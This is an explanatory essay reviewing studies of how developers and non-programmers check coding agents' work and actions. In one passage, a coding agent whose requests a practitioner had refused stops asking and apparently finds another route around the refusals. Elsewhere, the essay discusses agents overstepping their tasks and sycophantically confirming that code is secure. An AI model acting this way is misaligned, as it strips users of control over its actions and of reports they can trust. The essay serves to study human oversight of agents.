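A developer who reads every line of a diff can still miss some of what an agent did. The agent may also have deleted files, read passwords or changed a live database, and these actions may leave no trace in the finished code.

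Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they check agents' code and actions. Of these developers, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Among these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the survey does not show that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions.

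Inspecting diffs was a partial exception. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four risky types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to examine before they approve. More cautious developers may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to look closely at risky actions.

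The same survey casts doubt on the idea that skill leads people to act on the risks they know about. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved actions without close review more often than others did.

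A version of the perception-action gap also exists among professionals. Non-developers may fail to check code because they can't, but lack of skill doesn't explain the gap well among professionals. Lack of time probably explains some of it. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

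As Wu, Wermke and colleagues acknowledge, approving an action without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar or harmless, and some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary. The researchers also had to clean their data heavily, discarding 251 of 583 submissions for suspiciously short completion times and many others for reasons such as failed attention checks.

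Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people decide what to allow an agent to do. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the survey respondents, 73.9% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes, 67.0% said they read its logs or reasoning traces (its running account of what it is doing and why), and 39.1% said they used another tool or agent to check its work.

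Of the 115 people, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% said they had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. At least 41 people must have given both answers. The answers are compatible if people mean that they understand what they can see. One interviewee reported understanding only the agent's output and other "observable things". Another found it hard to know what helper agents were doing when several ran at once.

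Technical knowledge did not always make the agent's behavior clearer. One interviewee understood the basics of machine learning but not what the editor and its agent were doing behind the scenes. Knowing how to program helps someone judge a change to a file, but it doesn't tell them why the agent chose that change, what else it read, or where it sent the data, unless the tool records these things. On such questions, professionals are in roughly the same position as non-developers, though they can make more use of a log if there is one. The study did not include non-developers, so it can't show how large this remaining advantage is.

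Refusing an agent's requests may not ensure that it stays within the user's limits, as an incident from the interviews shows. A practitioner was using Codex to find a bug and refused several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on working. The practitioner concluded that it had found a way around the refusals, but could not tell whether the new method respected the limits they had set. The agent may have found a harmless alternative, but if an experienced user couldn't tell, someone who doesn't understand the commands would be even less likely to.

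The practitioners also described their attention slipping. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. This person could have read the code but checked the program much as a non-developer would.

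Most respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. This seems to conflict with the finding that developers of safety-critical systems approved actions more freely. Both could be true if individuals check their riskiest tasks more closely but some workplaces have looser habits overall. Or people may overestimate how careful they are.

### What people do when nobody asks them

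Records of behaviour help to separate those possibilities, though they mainly cover professionals. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. A rate that high could mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests are harmless.

The evidence from code review is mixed as well. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Another study, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that changes co-written with AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and that projects accepted them faster. These counts don't directly measure how carefully reviewers checked the code. Reviewers may discuss code more because they are checking it more closely or because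 it is harder to understand, and projects may accept a change quickly because it is simple.

Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring attention. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model and changed how they read it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. They also reviewed the code differently from how they said they intended to.

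Asking for approval more often does not guarantee that people will notice when an agent goes too far. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different approval systems. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

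## Whether people who cannot program find errors in an agent's explanation

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people who work in marketing and sales could find mistakes in code from a plain-language account of what it did. They hid the code, warned participants to expect mistakes and offered a bonus for finding them. Surveys and observations show how people check an agent's work, but not how well non-programmers could do with this much encouragement. The clinic manager would be in a similar position to the participants if they judged the booking app from the agent's summary.

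### Ten professionals and eight analyses

The ten participants in the first survey all had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had professional experience of programming or data science. They judged eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for a fictional television company. Each analysis answered a question a manager might ask, such as how discounts affect sales.

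Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, wrote the code for each analysis, revised it until it ran without errors, and then explained its methods and results. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations where necessary to make them faithful to the code and clear to non-specialists. They excluded faults that someone could find only by reading the code, such as a call to a nonexistent function. Every analysis still had at least one flaw in its approach that a reader could in principle notice from the explanation.

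Participants first restated the AI's method in their own words, then listed its shortcomings, including any missing steps. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants received $8 for the survey, and the three who did best received another $6.

The group found no flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person. Everyone missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision.

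One of the safety-critical flaws was in a task to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, so it could not determine whether $900 or $1,100 would have been better. Five of the ten participants noticed this flaw, which a reader can find without knowledge of programming or marketing by comparing the range in the task with the single price in the answer.

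In another task, the AI's explanation of why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates did not consider holidays. Most of the marketing professionals missed the omission, even though they know that holidays affect sales. This result is more worrying than the first, because non-programmers are expected to contribute domain expertise. Virk and Liu attribute the failures to the difficulty of applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. Many participants commented on the methods only in general terms. One marketing associate wrote of a comparison between two forecasting models, "There doesn't seem to be any obvious deficiencies in this kind of methodology".

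The participants did find some flaws in technical material. Of the flaws they identified, 72.2% involved data science, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required knowledge of neither. Virk and Liu report a total of 79 flaws, but the second and third percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 79. All three percentages fit a total of 54 flaws, with 39, 18 and 22 in the three categories. These counts add up to 79, so 79 is probably the number of category labels assigned, since one flaw could have several.

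Some criticisms were wrong. One participant thought the AI should have used more data to test its model than to train it, when the usual practice is the reverse. Because every analysis had a flaw, the survey can't show how often participants would reject a sound analysis.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Participants more often objected to something the AI had said than to something it had left out. In one task, the AI had to add variables that might help predict sales, and no participant named a variable it should have added but didn't.

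*From Process to Evidence* (2026) offers an explanation in its discussion of legal documents drafted by AI. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but has to redo the research to discover an important case that the AI failed to find. The marketers likewise had to work out for themselves why sales might peak, and then compare their answer with the AI's. The clinic manager can object at once on reading that every appointment lasts 20 minutes, but if the summary never mentions backups, they have to think of backups themselves.

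This can't be the whole explanation, because participants also missed choices that the AI had made. All ten missed that, when the AI looked for the best combination of marketing activities, it considered only the ranges that the company had used before. This ruled out spending more on advertising than in the past, which is an obvious thing to try.

Omissions are also not always harder to find than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Physicians may know better what a clinical text should contain than marketers know what a statistical analysis should contain. If so, the clinic manager might notice a missing appointment type but not a missing access check.

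### Clearer steps and added alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlook an AI's decisions when they are buried in a paragraph, or when no other option comes to mind. They ran a second survey with 18 people who met the same criteria, this time using explanations with clearly separated steps. Each person judged eight analyses. In four of them, every step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. Nine people saw each version of each task.

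When the explanation gave only the steps, 8 of 9 people noticed that the AI had tested just one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When it also gave the alternatives, 4 of 9 noticed.

The alternatives were often harder to understand than the flaw. In the forecasting task, for example, the AI reported a mean squared error of about 134 million. This is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error, but even that means little to someone who doesn't know the company's usual weekly sales. One alternative was R-squared, which describes how well a model fits on a scale from 0 to 100%. That is a good suggestion, but a reader needs some statistics to see why. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

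In three of the eight tasks, including the pricing task, people who saw the alternatives found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps. The alternatives seemed to help in four others, including the one about sales peaks, where people who saw them found the most flaws by a large margin. These flaws had little to do with the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have made people think harder in general.

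These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people. If the format made no difference, Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, puts the chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 at about 14%, and the chance for 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 at 13%. The second survey also changed the model's responses as well as the format, so the format may not be the only cause of any difference.

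A larger experiment on a different subject gives better evidence that clear steps help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for those who could move through highlighted steps one at a time, 82.5% for those who saw lines resembling code, and 85.6% for those who saw a diagram.

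Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90% and beaten every group. How often students could name the faulty step is more informative. They did so correctly 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 79.3% to 85.2% of the time with the other formats. Layout therefore seems to help people who can already judge each step, as undergraduates can with school arithmetic. The single-price flaw was also easy to judge once somebody saw it, but changing the layout doesn't help a marketer understand a step that uses mean squared error.

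Results with agents are less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how to present the work of a web-browsing agent. In the second study, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. A display built afterwards, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

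In the first of these studies, an agent's log listed three items as added to a food order, but the cart held only two. The participant believed the log. Virk and Liu's participants did not face this problem because the researchers had corrected the explanations. The participants also had a warning and a bonus, which most users don't. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of inexperienced people making charts with ChatGPT, found that they rarely checked a chart unless something looked wrong. In these respects, Virk and Liu's results probably overstate how many flaws people would find in everyday use. But as Virk and Liu point out, marketers might find more flaws in their usual work, where they know the company and the figures.

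The age of the model matters less, because the study measures whether people notice a mistake, and a newer model doesn't change what marketers know about statistics. A current agent would probably test the whole price range, so the study is a poor guide to how often AI makes such mistakes now. Newer models may also make subtler mistakes, and people in other professions may notice mistakes at different rates than marketers do.

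### Whether programmers would do better

Virk and Liu did not test any programmers, so their surveys can't show how much programming skill would help. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found that programmers also miss many errors in short pieces of AI-written code. They tested 86 people who knew Python. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Participants saw a short function, a description of its purpose and an assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct.

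Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which is better than chance. But if one assertion in ten were wrong, about five in six of the assertions they rejected would be correct. They were about equally confident when judging correct and incorrect assertions. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, each listed once. An incorrect assertion about it required a repeated item to appear twice, and only 10% of the people who saw that assertion realised it was wrong.

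Plain-language explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on agents' summaries, which nearly always leave something out. More experienced programmers did no better than the others, although the functions were short and the assertions came from older models.

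Participants did much better when they could compare the assertion with the description point by point. One incorrect assertion did not check that three numbers were whole numbers, and 75% of participants noticed the omission. The description mentioned whole numbers, so they could see what was missing. The marketers had no list of what a good analysis should include to compare against.

A little training may not be enough to read AI-written code accurately. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 32 students who had completed one programming course. The students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs, then read the AI's code and predicted what it would return. They got all three answers right in 59.3% of tasks from the description and 32.5% from the code, and they did worse when the code was faulty.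 Although the researchers had reminded them that the code might have bugs, 29 of the 32 gave the intended answer at least once when the code returned something else. Many of the students were unfamiliar with the compact style of Python that the AI used.

Programmers have a clearer advantage when they know the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), researchers planted small changes in code and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Remembering the original code helped them, and people remember less of what an AI wrote for them.

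Direct comparisons between programmers and non-programmers are rare. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification with three planted faults. All three reviewers noticed an ethical problem, surveillance with a hidden way to opt out, but only the programmer noticed an opening for SQL injection. Three people are too few to establish a general difference, though it is plausible that a psychologist would overlook SQL injection.

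Programming skill also doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of a technology company 30 minutes to use an agent to build a model that would predict which workers were likely to leave their jobs. The data did not record who had left. Agents tended to invent this information from the other columns, for instance by marking people who worked late as likely to leave, and then to predict it from the same columns. The resulting high accuracy therefore did not show that the models could predict who would leave. Of the 15 people who ended up with a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts failed to notice this flaw. The researchers defined expertise by experience and confidence in data science, so four of the five software engineers in the study counted as novices.

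The same 20 people then reviewed, without AI, a plan and a finished analysis in which Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects. Five were visible in the text, and between 5 and 14 people caught each of them. Some of these were omissions, such as leaving out everyone who had never used the product being studied, but the text mentioned the decision, so readers could question it. The other three required people to compare a claim with the evidence for it. Three people caught one of these, and nobody, including the five data scientists, caught the other two. In one of those two, the analysis found correlations of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship. The write-up explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but never mentioned that there was hardly any correlation.

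## Similar success rates and unequal understanding

Programmers also miss many errors in AI-written code, so a coding background may not help much when people work with an agent. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In sessions that added or changed at least one line of code, people in software-related occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

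Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and everyone else, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

Expertise at the task made a bigger difference. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above. 23% of nov ices' sessions did not even partly succeed, compared with 8% or 9% for the other groups. Most of the improvement was between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the task seems to help nearly as much as mastery.

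When sessions ran into trouble, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for people at the other levels. Experts had trouble less often and on more valuable tasks, so the two groups were probably stuck on different kinds of problem, although Anthropic tried to adjust for this.

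Anthropic concludes that people use the tool effectively because of domain expertise rather than coding ability. This makes sense for an app like the clinic's, where the agent can write the booking code but somebody has to tell it that new patients need 40 minutes. In separate interviews with heavy users of Claude, Anthropic found that the biggest barrier to judging its output was a lack of domain expertise rather than time pressure.

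If the conclusion is right, it is good news for a growing number of people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026 and grew fastest outside software development.

### How a model judged the sessions

Anthropic's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's own models, to infer each person's occupation, expertise and success from the transcripts. The researchers did not read individual transcripts, and they could not ask the users whether they got what they wanted.

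The model inferred people's occupations from the project's description, file names, vocabulary and any documents the person mentioned, such as legal filings or clinical data. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a legal worker. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

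The expertise ratings depended partly on what people asked Claude to verify. To judge success, the model first assessed whether the person had achieved their goal, then looked for hard evidence, such as passing tests, explicit confirmation from the user, or a commit (a saved version of the project's code). Verified success required both a favourable verdict and at least one piece of hard evidence. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

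Occupation is only a rough guide to technical background. A biologist who has written Python for ten years counts as a non-software worker, and people who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues. The 29% is therefore not a success rate for people who cannot code.

Mistakes in the labels would also tend to make the gap look smaller. For example, if one in five people under each label belonged under the other, a true gap of about eight points would show up as five. Johnston and colleagues could check their classifier against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. It labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. But that classifier sorts people by what they ask Codex to do, which is easier than distinguishing a lawyer who is writing software from a programmer who works for lawyers,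 as Anthropic's model had to.

Other problems could make the gap look larger than it is. Developers habitually run tests and commit code, which leaves hard evidence of success. A financial analyst who gets the right chart and closes the window has also succeeded, but leaves no such evidence unless they thank Claude first. This may be why the gap in partial success is only one point. Anthropic similarly suggests that the managers may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

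The argument that domain expertise matters more than coding skill has a more basic weakness, because the expertise scale mixes the two. In Anthropic's example of an expert session, the user shows deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment, and may well be a strong programmer. Anthropic controlled for the type, subject and value of the work and for whether the user had a software job, but not for coding skill. The results show that people do better when they know what they are doing, but can't separate the effect of knowing accounting from that of knowing Python. People may also fail to use their domain knowledge, as marketers did when they overlooked the effect of holidays on sales.

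The measures of expertise and success are also somewhat circular. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert for asking, and if the tests pass, they provide hard evidence that the session succeeded. This may explain part of the gap between 15% and 28–33%, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, since novices also did worse on partial success, which requires no hard evidence.

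*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well a model can judge success. The study collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Two of the researchers independently scored 90 sessions from 0 to 100. They ranked the sessions in a similar order, but their scores agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50 (1 would be perfect agreement). Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.60 against the scores the researchers settled on, the best result of any model they tried. Anthropic used the same model with different instructions and categories, so the model's accuracy there could differ.

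Random mistakes mostly cancel out over 400,000 sessions, but a consistent bias would still skew the results. For example, if the model tends to believe users who sound confident, experts will seem more successful than they are. Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic records and with a stronger model. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes, which supports that label but doesn't show whether the model judged success accurately.

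### When a verified success has a hidden fault

Suppose the clinic manager's app passes its tests, the agent commits the code, and the manager types "perfect, thanks". The session now has all three kinds of hard evidence, but any patient may still be able to open another patient's record. An app with this fault looks normal in ordinary use, so none of the evidence would reveal it unless somebody had tested for it.

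Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known patterns of security weakness, on the project before and after each commit. When the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, commits introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.15 when people and agents had both written some of the code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. In Anthropic's study, each of these commits could have counted as evidence of success.

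These rates call for some caution because a third of the findings concerned a single weakness in how projects refer to outside code in their automated jobs, and the sessions came from different projects. Baumann and colleagues call the 99% group "vibe coding", but they defined it by who wrote the code, so some of these developers may have read every line. A pattern-matching tool is also poorly suited to finding a missing access check, so the comparison provides little evidence about faults like the clinic's open records.

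User approval is just as ambiguous. Developers in the vibe-coding group kept 65.0% of the code that agents produced, compared with 55.9% when developers shared the writing with agents. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents' code may have been better, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

Even working code may not be ready to use. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It found that they often wrote code that worked but needed more tests, tidier formatting or better general quality. Newer agents probably do better, but code that passes tests may still have these problems.

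Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whether people later used the code or threw it away. It also sells Claude Code and gains if people without a coding background believe they can use it. The company has been open about its methods and their limits, and the small gap between occupations is believable. But that gap measures differences in how often people finished sessions, and a session may end long before anyone finds out whether the program was safe.

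### What 54 students knew about their own code

Balepur and colleagues tested how well people understand a program they have just made with an agent, which transcripts can't show. They randomly assigned 54 computing students to one of two AI tools and gave them 50 minutes to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. It resembles tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, but each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

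One group of students had an agent that edited their files. It showed each change as a diff, which they could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other group had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to adapt the snippets or write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

The agent group finished faster and met more of the 15 requirements the researchers scored. Everyone then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, which they could not see apart from any snippets in the questions.

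| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets comes from it? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Balepur and colleagues report the overall difference as a Cohen's d above 0.80. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

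d = (average of chatbot group − average of agent group) / standard deviation

A d of 0.80 means the two groups' averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 71% of the time.

The biggest gap was in how well students recognised their own code. When choosing between two snippets, the agent group was right 59.3% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. But this mostly tests memory, and people who repair a program usually have it open in front of them. The questions about a snippet's purpose are closer to repair work because students could see the snippet, and the agent group did much worse on those too.

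The two groups did about equally well on the last type of question, which is arguably the most useful for repair. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. Each student had only three such questions, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 17 points in either direction.

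The agent group also spent less time with the code because they finished sooner, and they had less reason to learn it because they did not know that they would need it later. A developer who expected to maintain the game might have read more carefully. The students were aware of the problem. Agent users reported weaker understanding than chatbot users, and students who said they understood their code generally scored higher. Agent users still preferred the agent for future tasks.

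*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* describes a similar trade-off. Students who used ChatGPT averaged 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those who worked without AI. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

The loss of understanding seems to come from not writing the code rather than from AI help in general. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder (2026)*, people answered questions about code the researchers had supplied, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with an AI assistant and 3.23 without one. Most people scored near the top, though, so the quiz could have missed a moderate effect.

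### Where background still made a difference

Balepur and colleagues tested the students' knowledge of web languages beforehand. In the chatbot group, students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games. In the agent group, quiz scores did not predict accuracy, because nearly everyone did well. But the scores strongly predicted how well students in both groups understood their games. Two agent users could therefore submit equally good games and differ widely in how well they understood them. The accuracy of a student's game added almost nothing to a prediction of how well they understood it.

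This fits the small gap between occupations that Anthropic found, but the result may depend on how the researchers set the task. The students had a written list of requirements, and about 79% of the prompts to the agent simply copied from it. Outside an experiment, somebody has to work out the requirements first.

Background did matter in an experiment that gave people less to copy. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, asked 100 students to build small web applications through prompts alone, without seeing any code. In one task, the students tried out a finished application and then prompted the AI to reproduce it. A grader scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

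Students who did better on a computer science test also built better applications. The correlation was 0.39, so test scores accounted for about 15% of the variation in their results. Adjusting for general reasoning ability reduced the correlation to 0.28. Students with stronger writing skills also tended to build better applications, but that correlation of 0.29 was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

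Familiarity with AI probably doesn't explain the advantage, because students who used language models more frequently scored slightly lower and were no better at computer science. Training in computer science may instead teach people to notice what an application does in unusual cases and to describe it completely. The average score was only 45%, which left far more room for differences in skill to affect scores than in the game experiment.

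All 100 students had taken an introductory computing course, so the study can't show how people with no background would have done. But it gives good reason to think that coding knowledge still matters when people can't see the code.

### Working without the agent

After the questions, Balepur and colleagues gave the students 20 minutes to extend their games by colouring the symbols, adding a reset button and letting players win by occupying all four corners. This time everyone had only the chatbot, so the agent group had to work on the code themselves.

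The agent group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a model of the factors affecting the scores, the group's better starting code raised its score by about 18 percentage points, and its weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. Including a small remaining effect, the net advantage was about four points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The study did not randomly assign how well students understood their code, so another factor, such as conscientiousness, could explain part of the link between comprehension and the later score.

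Comprehension was also related to how students accepted the agent's edits. When students sent their next prompt without pressing "accept" or "reject", the editor accepted the pending changes automatically. The six who did this at least once averaged 61.5% on the questions, while the seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%. The file-by-file group had also scored higher on the background quiz. The link remained after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but the groups were very small and could overlap, and they treat the result as exploratory. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading each change probably helps, but it may not give people the understanding they would get from writing the code.

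### Repairing a program and answering for it

Anthropic's findings and those of Balepur and colleagues can both be right, because people can get a program to work without knowing what is in it. In the game experiment, agent-group participants from different technical backgrounds had similar results but unequal understanding of their programs.

The difference in understanding matters less for later repairs if the agent can still do them. Suppose an accountant's reconciliation script starts counting some invoices twice. The accountant can spot the wrong total, find two invoices that trigger it and tell the agent what the answer should be. If the agent fixes the script, the accountant has lost little by not knowing the code. The extension task doesn't contradict this, since people did it without the agent. But if the agent's repairs keep failing, the accountant will need help from someone who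 can read the script and find the cause.

The developer who prompted an agent won't necessarily understand the program it wrote. The students in the game experiment had several years of coding experience on average, yet many could barely recognise their own program minutes after submitting it. An employer who expects a developer to maintain an agent's program should therefore allow time for reading it, preferably before the program fails.

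Being responsible for a program requires another kind of knowledge. If a patient asks the clinic manager who can read their record, the manager needs to know the access rules and whether the app enforces them. Someone can succeed in a session without this kind of knowledge. They can also score well on the comprehension questions, which covered things like how the page displays the board. A developer might recognise every function in the clinic's app without knowing who is allowed to open which record. The manager knows who is allowed, but can't read the code to check that the app enforces those rules.

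Neither study tested people with no programming experience on the safety of software in real use. Anthropic's users probably included some such people, but the analysis did not identify them or follow their programs after the session. All the students in the game experiment could program, and their game stored no personal data.

Balepur and colleagues measured a loss of understanding compared with writing the code oneself, which the clinic manager could never have done. The manager's alternatives were to hire a developer, buy a ready-made booking system or keep using a paper diary. With either of the first two, somebody would at least have understood the code.

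## Why polished results and the agent's own reports are believed

The clinic manager has nobody at hand who understands the code, so they are likely to judge the app by how finished it looks and by what the agent says about it. Both can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's work when it is wrong. A finished appearance can make the manager less inclined to check. Even a manager who wants to check may have no evidence beyond the agent's report and its answers to further questions on matters such as who can open a patient's record.

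### Fewer questions about finished work

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude on its chat website from one week in January 2026. A language model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. In 1,209 conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as an app, a piece of code or a document. The table compares these conversations with the other 8,621.

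| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave more direction when Claude was making something for them, but they questioned the result less. The drops in questioning are modest, as a difference of 5.2 percentage points amounts to about 63 of the 1,209 conversations.

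The drop in questioning is still odd, because people refined artifacts more than other work. Across the whole sample, people who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as people who didn't, and four times as likely to notice missing context. Perhaps people refine an app mainly by asking for changes they can see, such as a bigger button, which doesn't require them to think about how the app works.

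Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. It also offers other explanations. Users may have tested the result elsewhere, by running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague. This is quite likely for software, and a successful test may not show up in the conversation. For some artifacts, appearance may have mattered more than factual accuracy. Claude may also have missed less context when users had explained their goals and given examples.

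The index can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by giving people the same program with either a polished or a plain screen and recording every check they made.

The sample also leaves out anyone who took the first version of an app and never replied, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. Anthropic did not divide the users by technical background, so the measured difference applies to Claude's users in general. It thinks these users were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI. The effect may be larger for people who can't program, since a manager who has never heard of access control has fewer questions to ask, but Anthropic did not measure this. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers did not report significantly more trust in code they didn't understand than professionals did.

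### When the agent agrees with the user

Anthropic advises people to ask whether a polished result is accurate and whether anything is missing. If they ask Claude, the answer is another of Claude's own reports. Anthropic's index counts asking Claude to explain its reasoning as a way of evaluating the work. How much such questions help depends on how reliable Claude's answers are.

One reason to doubt an agent's answers is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) warns that people may overlook mistakes and security risks if an agent keeps confirming their expectations. It tells users not to treat the AI's agreement as proof that code is correct, robust or secure, and recommends asking neutral questions that don't suggest a preferred answer.

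The clinic manager might ask the agent, "The patient records are secure now, aren't they?" Suppose again that 30% of such apps let patients open each other's records, and that the agent says yes for 98% of the sound apps and 90% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 apps, it would say yes for 686 sound ones and 270 faulty ones. A yes would lower the probability that patients can open each other's records only from 30% to about 28%.

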